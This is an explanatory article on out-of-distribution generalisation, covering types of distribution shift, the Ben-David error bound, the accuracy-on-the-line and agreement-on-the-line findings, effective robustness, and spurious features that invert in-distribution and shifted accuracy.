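# Out-of-distribution generalisation as the target when deployment data differ from training data

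## What changes between training and deployment, and which error matters?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Developers usually train a classifier on one part of a dataset and report its accuracy on the rest. Both parts come from the same distribution, so the score measures in-distribution (ID) performance. Users then apply the classifier to other patients, other countries or later years, where the data come from a different distribution and are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers study when the ID score reliably predicts OOD performance, why it sometimes misleads, and which training methods give the best OOD performance.

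One well-studied case is tumour detection in microscope slides from the Camelyon17 dataset, which contains images of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients at five hospitals. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cut these slides into small patches and trained a standard network to decide whether each patch contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes the split as 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, an ID test set of 33,560 other patches from the same 30 slides, and an OOD test set of 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. The network reached 93.2% accuracy on the ID set and 70.3% at the new hospital. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. The disease and the question were the same at every hospital, but Koh and colleagues cite earlier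 work on similar data that points to differences in how laboratories stain the tissue.

### Two distributions and two risks

Let P_train be the distribution of pairs (x, y) that produced the training data, where x is an input such as an image and y its label, and let P_deploy be the distribution of pairs that the model meets in use. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a classifier h under a distribution P is its expected loss:

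R_P(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ], for (x, y) drawn from P.

With the 0–1 loss, a classifier's risk is its error rate. Every classifier h has two risks, R_train(h) on the training distribution and R_deploy(h) on the deployment distribution, and its users care about R_deploy(h).

Nobody knows P_train exactly, so developers replace the expectation with an average over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i), and look for a classifier that makes it small. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a model. Its objective doesn't account for any distribution other than the one the training examples came from.

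The average loss on the training examples understates R_train(h), because h was chosen to fit them. Held-out test examples also come from P_train but play no part in the fitting, so the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of R_train(h). Its sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the test set's size. For 33,560 patches and an accuracy of 93.2%, the standard error would be about 0.14 percentage points if the patches were independent, which patches from the same slide are not quite. A test set ten times as large would reduce this error but not the 23-point drop at the new hospital, because it would still contain no information about P_deploy.

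Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) state in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a test set has to reflect the data the model will encounter elsewhere if its score is to predict future performance. In three of five comparisons, their pneumonia detectors for chest X-rays did significantly worse outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) add in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that data encountered after deployment come without correct labels, which makes a failure hard to notice.

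A drop from the ID score to the OOD score can reflect both the shift and harder deployment data. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Some regions grow wheat more densely, and dense wheat is harder to count even for a model trained there. To separate the two causes, one can train a second model on data that include the deployment regions and score both models on the same deployment images. Wheat detection accuracy was 63.3% for the second model and 49.6% for the first, so most of that difference comes from the shift. The Camelyon17 comparison has no such control, so part of its gap could arise because images from the deployment hospital are harder to classify.

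### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y), and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A hospital might train a model mostly on scans of older patients and then use it on younger ones. The mix of images changes, but a given image still warrants the same diagnosis. Castro and colleagues note that a predictor learned on one population then remains valid on the other, provided the training data cover the kinds of input that occur in deployment and the model is flexible enough to fit all of them. A model that is too simple can reduce its errors on some kinds of input only by making more on others, and the common remedy is to weight each training example by p_deploy(x)/p_train(x).

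The staining difference in Camelyon17 looks like covariate shift, since a new stain does not turn healthy tissue into tumour. But if the training hospitals never used that stain, the coverage condition fails and the reassurance no longer holds. The definition of covariate shift also becomes unclear. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual measures of change in P(y | x) are ill-defined when training and deployment inputs do not overlap, because an input that never occurs in training has no training-time conditional distribution to compare with. The paper instead pairs training inputs with deployment inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then compares the labels within each pair.

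Label shift is a change in P(y) with P(x | y) fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before but more patients have it. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) must then change. Suppose a certain shadow is five times as likely on the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia as on that of a patient without. The shadow implies a 6% chance of pneumonia at a site where 1.2% of X-rays show the disease, and a 72% chance at a site where 34.2% do. (The factor of five is invented, but the two prevalences are those of the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai data in the study by Zech and colleagues.) A model calibrated at one site will give badly wrong probabilities at the other, though it separates patients with and without pneumonia equally well. Reweighting the classes by p_deploy(y)/p_train(y)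 is an easy correction when the new prevalence is known.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) caused by a change in the labelling rule. Two clinics may grade the same lesion on different scales, or one may have trainees label images while the other uses senior radiologists. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy beyond recalibrating the labels or annotating the data again.

These shifts are hard to tell apart in practice. A new scanner and a rise in prevalence can change a model's outputs in similar ways, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), but the correction for prevalence works only if nothing else has changed, and often several things have. Castro and colleagues suggest asking first whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. A tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a scan depends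 on the scan, so one should look for changes in the patients and annotators. A biopsy result indicates the disease that produced the image, so one should look for changes in prevalence and in how the disease appears. New scanners can affect either kind of task.

### The same task or a new one

Covariate shift and label shift are label-preserving, which means the distribution of inputs or the proportions of the labels change, but the set of labels and their meaning stay the same. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to identify the species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 possible labels, and the test photographs come from cameras not used in training. The trained classifier can be run unchanged on the new photographs, so R_deploy(h) is well defined, though it may or may not be close to R_train(h).

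A new-task shift, which some papers call class-level shift, introduces labels that the model was not trained on. If the same species classifier is used on a continent where none of its 182 species live, every answer it can give is wrong, whatever its ID accuracy was. We then need to know whether the network learned anything that would help in building a classifier for the new species. Concept shift falls between the two cases because the labels keep their names but change their meaning. Like a new task, it usually requires newly labelled data.

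This distinction corresponds to two parts of a neural network, the backbone and the head. The backbone, all the layers but the last, turns an input into a feature vector φ(x). The head, the last linear layer, multiplies this vector by a weight matrix to get one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The old head is useless for a task with new labels, because each of its outputs stands for an old label, but the backbone may still be useful. In-distribution (ID) accuracy measures the two parts together, so it cannot show how useful the backbone would be with another head. A linear probe, which is a new head trained on the frozen backbone, tests this directly.

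Most practical image classifiers have already been through one new-task shift. Developers first train a network on a large general dataset (pretraining), then continue training some or all of its weights on the task they care about (fine-tuning). Zech and colleagues took a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by the object they show, attached new final layers, and fine-tuned it to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Moving from labelling objects in photographs to detecting pneumonia is a new-task shift. Using the finished detector at another hospital is a label-preserving shift if the hospitals agree on what counts as pneumonia. A pretrained network that handles one of these shifts well may not handle the other well.

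### A bound on the error after the shift

For label-preserving shifts there is a classic theoretical answer to the question of what R_deploy(h) depends on. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers with two possible outputs and the 0–1 loss. They call the training distribution the source S and the deployment distribution the target T. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learning algorithm can choose from, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of h on source and target. Then for every h in H:

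ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

The source error ε_S(h) is R_train(h), the quantity that a held-out test set estimates.

The divergence d(S, T) compares the two input distributions without using labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of classifiers in H, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. It measures disagreement because two classifiers that agree on every source input cannot be told apart using source data, yet one of them is wrong wherever they disagree on the target.

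The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S(g) + ε_T(g), that any classifier g in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let g be the best joint classifier. On the target, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(g). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

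Low source error alone does not guarantee low target error, as two examples show. Suppose that in the training hospitals every tumour patch has a dark stain and every healthy patch a pale one, while at the new hospital the pattern is reversed. A classifier that uses only the stain has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. A classifier that uses the cells is right everywhere, so λ is 0, but the two classifiers agree on every source patch and disagree on every target patch, so ½ d is 1. Both have zero training loss, so ERM could select either. In the second example, the images have the same distribution at both hospitals, but the new hospital has swapped the two labels. Here d is 0 and λ is 1, and every classifier with a source error of 0 has a target error of 1.

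One can estimate the divergence without target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the larger the divergence. Zech and colleagues in effect ran this experiment. Their network identified the hospital system behind 99.95% of the X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. For a class of networks able to do this, ½ d is above 0.99, and the bound then allows any target error. Yet the pneumonia detectors trained at each of these sites did far better than chance at the other. A high value of the bound therefore does not predict failure, and for large neural networks the value will often be high.

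The joint error λ is even harder to estimate, because it involves ε_T(g), which requires target labels to compute. This matters for methods that try to lower the bound by training the backbone until source and target features look alike, because such training reduces d but may discard information that the target task needs and so raise λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a measurement in which the features of one well-known method of this kind had a much higher joint error than those of an ordinary pretrained network.

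The bound also assumes that source and target share one set of labels. Under a new-task shift, ε_T(h) has no sensible definition, so the theory cannot predict whether a backbone will transfer.

### When in-distribution error is still the right target

If deployment data come from the training distribution, the model should minimise in-distribution (ID) error. A model that reads scans from the same machines, for the same kind of patient, within months of training comes close to meeting this condition. Even then, average error can hide poor performance on some groups. In a WILDS dataset of online comments, a toxicity classifier had 92.2% accuracy overall but 56.0% on the group where it did worst. Koh and colleagues defined the groups by the demographic identities that comments mention and by whether the comments were toxic. If the classifier has to work for every group, average error is the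 wrong target, even when the deployment data match the training data.

ID error is also a reasonable target under covariate shift when the training data cover the deployment inputs well and the model is flexible. The best predictor is then the same function under both distributions, and enough data will bring ERM close to it. With limited data, the model's errors may still be concentrated on inputs that were rare in training but are common in deployment.

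Some shifts do little harm. Koh and colleagues found no appreciable drop in performance for several real ones, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and sentiment classification of restaurant and business reviews across users and years. They left these out of the WILDS benchmark, which they built from shifts that cause large drops, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a change of setting hurts performance. The surest check in a particular case is a labelled sample from deployment. With 400 independent examples, the standard error of a 70% accuracy would be about 2.3 points, small enough to reveal a gap like the one in Camelyon17. Developers who cannot get that many labels have to judge from ID accuracy.

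## When does accuracy on the training distribution predict accuracy after a shift?

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues allows almost any deployment error when the two input distributions differ a lot, but the accuracies of real models usually follow a much more regular pattern. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by Miller, Taori and colleagues, described this pattern in its current form. For many shifts, OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy when both are plotted on a suitable scale. Where this holds, a developer without labelled deployment data can pick the model with the highest ID accuracy.

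Researchers had already rebuilt the test sets of standard benchmarks, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on the new images. Across models, accuracy on the new test set rose roughly linearly with accuracy on the original. Miller and colleagues asked whether this pattern was specific to these reproductions.

### Thousands of models on a few lines

In "Accuracy on the Line", Miller et al. (2021) trained many models independently on each training distribution, scored each model on an in-distribution test set and a shifted one, and plotted one point per model. They trained more than 3,000 models in total and ran about 100,000 evaluations. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression on raw pixels.

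Most of the experiments started from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are reproductions of its test set, CINIC-10 and STL-10 use nearly the same classes but draw their images from other sources, and CIFAR-10-C applies 19 synthetic corruptions, such as fog and blur, to the original test images. ImageNet-V2 is a reproduction of the ImageNet test set. In the YCB-Objects task, a model estimates the position and orientation of an object in a rendered image, and the shift changes the background textures. In FMoW, a model classifies the type of building or land use in a satellite image. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018, and a model's OOD score is its accuracy in the world region where it does worst. iWildCam is the wildlife-camera task from WILDS, scored by macro F1, an average over species that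 gives rare ones equal weight.

The table lists the fits. R² is the share of the variation in the transformed OOD score that the straight line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
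| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | new textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation or optimiser settings moved it along the line but not off it, as did stopping training early or training on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. The iWildCam fits are clearly weaker, partly because many species have ten or fewer test images, which makes their scores noisy.

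### The probit scale

The axes in these plots show the probit transform of accuracy, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transform maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. It stretches the region near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. Raw accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so they can follow a straight line only over a limited range, whereas probit values are unbounded. On ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, the transform raised R² from 0.98 to 1.0 after rounding. The logit transform, log(p/(1 − p)), works about as well.

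The CIFAR-10.2 line shows what this means in accuracy points. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted it to neural networks only and obtained

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.768 · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.287.

A network with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.282, which the line maps to 0.697, or 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. At 95% ID accuracy, the line gives 83.6%, so a five-point increase in ID accuracy corresponds to nearly eight points in predicted OOD accuracy.

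The strongest argument for optimising ID accuracy is that ordinary progress on the training distribution carries over to the shifted one, often to several shifted ones at once, and developers can measure it without deployment data. Methods designed for robustness have a poor record. Miller and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which adversarial training, data augmentation and distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, did no better than ERM on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and FMoW. They conjecture that on shifts like CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, ID accuracy determines the OOD accuracy of any ERM model to within one percentage point.

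Even that precision may not be enough to choose between good models. On the CIFAR-10.2 line, raising ID accuracy from 95% to 95.5% predicts a gain of slightly under one point in OOD accuracy, so deviations of one point from the line could reverse the order of two such models. A high R² doesn't rule this out, because R² depends heavily on the range of models plotted. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that predict OOD performance, includes a case where a few very inaccurate models produce a high R² although the rank correlation is low.

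### Shifts without a line

Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset from several hospitals, is the clearest exception. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at the new hospital ranging from chance level to 95%. The R² between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.40. Averaging each model over ten training runs left it at 0.39, so random variation in training does not explain the scatter. With ImageNet pretraining, R² fell to 0.05. Varying the colours of the training images to imitate staining differences between laboratories raised average OOD accuracy and brought R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. However, all these models had high ID accuracy, so the fit may not extend to weaker ones.

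Part of the scatter may arise because the test set's patches come from only ten slides, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent images. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building test sets of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.2 photographs and altered copies of them. The linear fit was poor with one or two distinct photographs per class and good with hundreds.

A faulty ID test set can also hide a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. An early version of iWildCam randomly split the images from the training cameras into training and ID test sets. Wildlife cameras shoot in bursts, so near-copies of training images ended up in the ID test set. Fine-tuned models all scored high on that test set, while their OOD scores varied widely. The later version split the images by date, which produced the fits in the table.

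For several of the synthetic corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, there is no clear linear relationship between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy after the shift. Adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel gave one of the worst fits, with an R² of 0.44.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues give a simple model that reproduces both the line and its failure under Gaussian noise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the input x is a vector of d numbers with mean yμ and independent normal noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of θᵀx.

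The prediction is right when y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so the classifier's accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)). Applying the probit transform removes Φ:

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now suppose the shift changes the mean to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise level to γσ. Substituting these values gives

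Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

The first term gives every classifier the same line, with slope α/γ. Only the last term can move a classifier off this line. θ depends only on the training data and Δ is independent of those data, so θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one. In high dimensions, two such directions are almost perpendicular, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier lies within (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d) of the line.

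In their simulation, d was 100,000, α was 0.7, β was 0.5, γ was 1 and σ was about 0.032, which makes the last term typically about 0.05. The line predicts that a classifier with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy will reach 75.8% after the shift, and a term of 0.05 on the probit scale changes this figure by about 1.6 percentage points. Nearest-neighbour and random-forest classifiers followed the same line, though the proof covers only linear classifiers.

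The linear relationship can fail when the noise has a more general covariance matrix Σ, so that σ‖θ‖ becomes √(θᵀΣθ). If the shift keeps μ fixed and changes the covariance to Σ′, the ratio of the OOD probit value to the ID one is √(θᵀΣθ / θᵀΣ′θ). All classifiers lie on a single line through the origin only if this ratio is the same for every θ. This holds when Σ′ = cΣ, and the slope is then 1/√c. If the shift instead adds independent noise of equal variance to each coordinate, the ratio varies with θ unless Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

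Two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have very different accuracy after a shift. Suppose each uses a single feature, with noise variances of 0.5 and 0.005, the values in Miller and colleagues' simulation of this case, and both have 93.3% ID accuracy, a probit value of 1.5. Adding noise of variance 0.125 to each feature increases the first variance by a quarter, and the accuracy of the classifier using that feature falls to 91.0%. The second variance rises to 0.13, 26 times its original value, and the other classifier's accuracy falls to 61.6%. If the shift had instead multiplied both variances by 1.25, both classifiers would have 91.0% accuracy. A penalty on large weights reduces reliance on faint, low-noise features, and in the simulation the classifiers with stronger penalties did best after the shift.

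To test the explanation on images, Miller and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 with noise that had the same covariance as the images themselves. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The derivation also relies on Δ being independent of θ. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a Δ that points against θ, which makes the last term large. Pretraining on data that contain information about Δ can lift a model above the line. The theory is still incomplete, since it doesn't predict which real shifts will have a line or explain, for example, why fog gives one.

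### Effective robustness

If higher ID accuracy alone raises OOD accuracy, a better OOD score does not show that a training method made the model more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. One falls from 80% to 75% accuracy under a shift, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

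Their solution is to compare each model with the line. Let β(x) now denote the OOD accuracy that the line through standard models predicts for ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

A model with 95% ID accuracy and 83.6% OOD accuracy lies on the CIFAR-10.2 line, so its effective robustness is 0. Replacing a random 6% of its answers with random guesses among the ten classes lowers its ID accuracy to about 90% and its OOD accuracy to about 79.2%. The line predicts 75.7% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of 3.5 points, although it is worse on both distributions. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes in the model it is applied to. In this example, it is a loss of more than four points.

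*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* evaluates 204 ImageNet models using two measures. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy after a shift minus the accuracy predicted by the trend line for standard models. Relative robustness is the change in accuracy after a shift when a robustness method is applied to a model. Some of the networks were trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points for one common architecture. On shifts between datasets, most robustness methods left models on the trend line. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but their effective robustness was modest, at 2.1 points for a network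 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. More data did not guarantee a gain, since of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other −0.23.

The baseline is not always a single straight line. ImageNet-A contains only images that the network ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models, ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy, so Taori and colleagues fitted two line segments.

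Pretraining also sometimes moves models off the line. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and on FMoW, the networks' scores improved along the existing line. On iWildCam, the fine-tuned networks formed a different line. When they applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, the gap between the original test set and CIFAR-10.2 shrank but did not close. That suggests the usual drop occurs partly because training on CIFAR-10 favours patterns specific to it, and partly because the new test images are harder for these models.

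### Estimating the line without labels

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate, for neural networks, whether ID and OOD accuracy follow a line and where that line lies, without labelled OOD data. They used the agreement between two models, which is the fraction of inputs on which the models make the same prediction. Across more than 20 shifts, when ID and OOD accuracy followed a line, so did ID and OOD agreement between pairs of networks, with almost the same slope and intercept, and when accuracy showed no clear line, neither did agreement. They call this pattern agreement-on-the-line.

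To estimate OOD accuracy, one computes the agreement of every pair in a set of networks on both ID validation data and unlabelled deployment data, applies a probit transform, and fits a line through the pairs. If the line fits well, one uses it to estimate each network's OOD accuracy from its accuracy on labelled ID data. A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the deployment data. The networks can be checkpoints from a single training run, which gave only slightly worse estimates.

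With the refined version, the mean error was about 2 points or less on most shifts that had a line, for example 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on FMoW. The error was 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 because the agreement and accuracy lines differ there. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line (slope 0.839, intercept −0.226) gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Errors were larger on Camelyon17 (5.5 points) and iWildCam (5.0), but a user could have anticipated this without any labels from the low R² values for agreement (0.23 and 0.42).

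The method is also less reliable for random forests, kernel machines and other models that are not neural networks, because their agreement line often differs from their accuracy line even when both are straight. Theory predicts that agreement also stops tracking accuracy when the ratio of rare to dominant features changes. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes an experiment that regrouped images by how much blue they contained in order to change this ratio. No check on unlabelled data can be conclusive, because in an extreme case every network could identify tumours by a stain that means the opposite at a new hospital. The networks would then agree with each other there and all be wrong.

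### What later work has confirmed

Later studies suggest that the original claim often holds, with known exceptions. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes the linear relation as typical of common shift benchmarks, but lists Camelyon17 and the question-answering dataset SearchQA as exceptions. Other researchers have found shifts where the correlation is negative. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between in-domain and out-of-domain performance as expected, and controls for it statistically before looking for anything else. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), in-distribution loss predicted loss on out-of-distribution code better than geometric properties of the models' representations did.

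Average ID and OOD accuracy may be linearly related even when other scores are not. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines shifts in which the mix of labels from each data source changes, and measures accuracy on the group where a model does worst. Across five training runs, ID worst-group accuracy did not correlate strongly with OOD worst-group accuracy, though five runs are few for estimating a correlation. The size of the shift predicted OOD worst-group accuracy well.

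Developers can also compute measures other than accuracy from the training distribution, such as sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights are perturbed. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether measures that rank models well on ordinary CIFAR-10 images still do so on corrupted ones. They trained three small convolutional architectures with many hyperparameter settings, computed every measure from CIFAR-10 alone, and evaluated the models on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of small perturbations. They used the measures to predict the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images.

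Measures that predicted the generalisation gap on ordinary images did not reliably predict it on corrupted images, while some that barely predicted it on ordinary images did so on corrupted ones. Sharpness measures were the most consistent. Results also depended on the models compared. For one architecture, many measures were no better than chance at ranking models that differed only in learning rate, but did better when the models differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

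Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose one model from each of 26 sets. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the model with the smallest gap in the set and 1 for the model with the largest. Mean regret was 0.132 for the best sharpness measure, 0.178 for accuracy on held-out ordinary images, and 0.394 for random choice. The intervals for sharpness and accuracy overlap (0.084 to 0.188 and 0.111 to 0.255), and with either measure the model chosen was in the best fifth of its set 58% of the time. Loss on the same held-out images did no better than random choice, with a mean regret of 0.435.

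Nakai and colleagues stress that a model can have a small gap and still have low OOD accuracy, because it may be poor on both distributions. Their main analysis reduces this problem by keeping only models with an average training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. A misclassified example contributes at least 0.69 to that loss, so these models misclassify at most about 1.4% of the training images, and differences in the gap should mostly reflect accuracy on the altered images. But they did not choose this threshold in advance, and some comparisons between families of measures changed when they removed it. The benchmark includes only small networks and synthetic corruptions, so we cannot tell from it which measure would work best for larger models or natural shifts.

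## When does a gain in training-distribution accuracy mean a loss after the shift?

A model can gain ID accuracy while losing OOD accuracy if the gain comes from a feature whose relation to the label changes in deployment. Across many models, this produces an inverse correlation between the two accuracies. The Gaussian model that explains "accuracy on the line" does not cover this case, because it moves the class means in a random direction, almost perpendicular to any classifier's weights. A two-feature example shows what happens when the shift affects a feature the classifier has learned to use.

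### A classifier with two features

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature x₁ and a second feature x₂ each equal y plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + a·x₂, where the weight a sets how much it relies on the second feature.

This is the earlier Gaussian model with μ = (1, 1), σ = 1 and weights θ = (1, a), so its accuracy formula, Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), gives

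ID accuracy = Φ((1 + a) / √(1 + a²)).

Training accuracy is 84.1% for a = 0, 91.0% for a = 0.5 and 92.1% for a = 1. It is highest at a = 1 because the two features are equally informative, so ERM with plenty of data will learn a weight close to 1.

Now suppose that in deployment the mean of x₂ becomes b·y instead of y, while x₁ and the noise stay the same. The second feature keeps its full strength if b = 1, carries no information if b = 0 and reverses its sign if b = −1. The same calculation gives

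OOD accuracy = Φ((1 + ab) / √(1 + a²)).

The table shows accuracy for three values of b and for a different kind of shift, which leaves both means unchanged and doubles the standard deviation of the noise on both features.

| Weight a | ID | Noise doubled on both | x₂ at half strength (b = 0.5) | x₂ uninformative (b = 0) | x₂ reversed (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
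| 0.5 | 91.0% | 74.9% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

Doubling the noise halves every classifier's probit value, so the classifiers lie on a line with slope ½ and keep their order. Reversing x₂ reverses their order, and the classifier with the highest ID accuracy does no better than guessing OOD. If u and v are the ID and OOD probit values after a reversal, then u² + v² = 2 for every a, so the classifiers lie on a circle. The circle gets steeper between a = 0 and a = 1. The first 6.9-point gain in ID accuracy comes with a loss of about 17 points of OOD accuracy, and the last 1.1-point gain comes with a loss of another 17.

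A gain in ID accuracy can lower OOD accuracy even without a complete reversal. The best weight after the shift is a = b, so the classifier tuned to the training distribution (a = 1) relies too much on x₂ whenever b is below 1. When b = 0.5, OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy and then falls. Once b drops below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the classifier with a = 1 does worse after the shift than one that ignores x₂.

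### Spurious features and shortcuts

When b is zero or negative, x₂ is a spurious feature. It predicts the label in the training data, but in deployment its relationship to the label disappears or reverses. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the usual example. If most training photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, a model may classify any animal on green grass as a cow.

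The ColoredMNIST benchmark reproduces the reversal with handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label, with the opposite sign in one group of images. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) uses three groups, called +90%, +80% and −90% after the strength and direction of the correlation. Standard methods reached high accuracy on the first two and low accuracy on the third. Adding a +70% group left the worst group far behind, but adding a −80% group, which has the direction of correlation that occurs in deployment, brought it much closer to the others.

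Training data often contain some examples in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a 2020 paper, gives a lower bound on the weight that a classifier puts on a spurious feature. The bound holds only if these examples are a small enough minority, and the minority must be smaller when the feature is fainter.

### Inverse correlations on real data

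In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found inverse correlations on real data by examining each network separately and at several stages of training. Earlier large comparisons of models had found almost none, and some researchers had concluded that real shifts are too mild to cause such correlations.

Their main experiment used Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, froze each backbone and retrained only the head, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 classifiers. Among heads on the same backbone, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital, but the differences were small. In close-up plots for another held-out hospital, both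 accuracies varied by only a few points.

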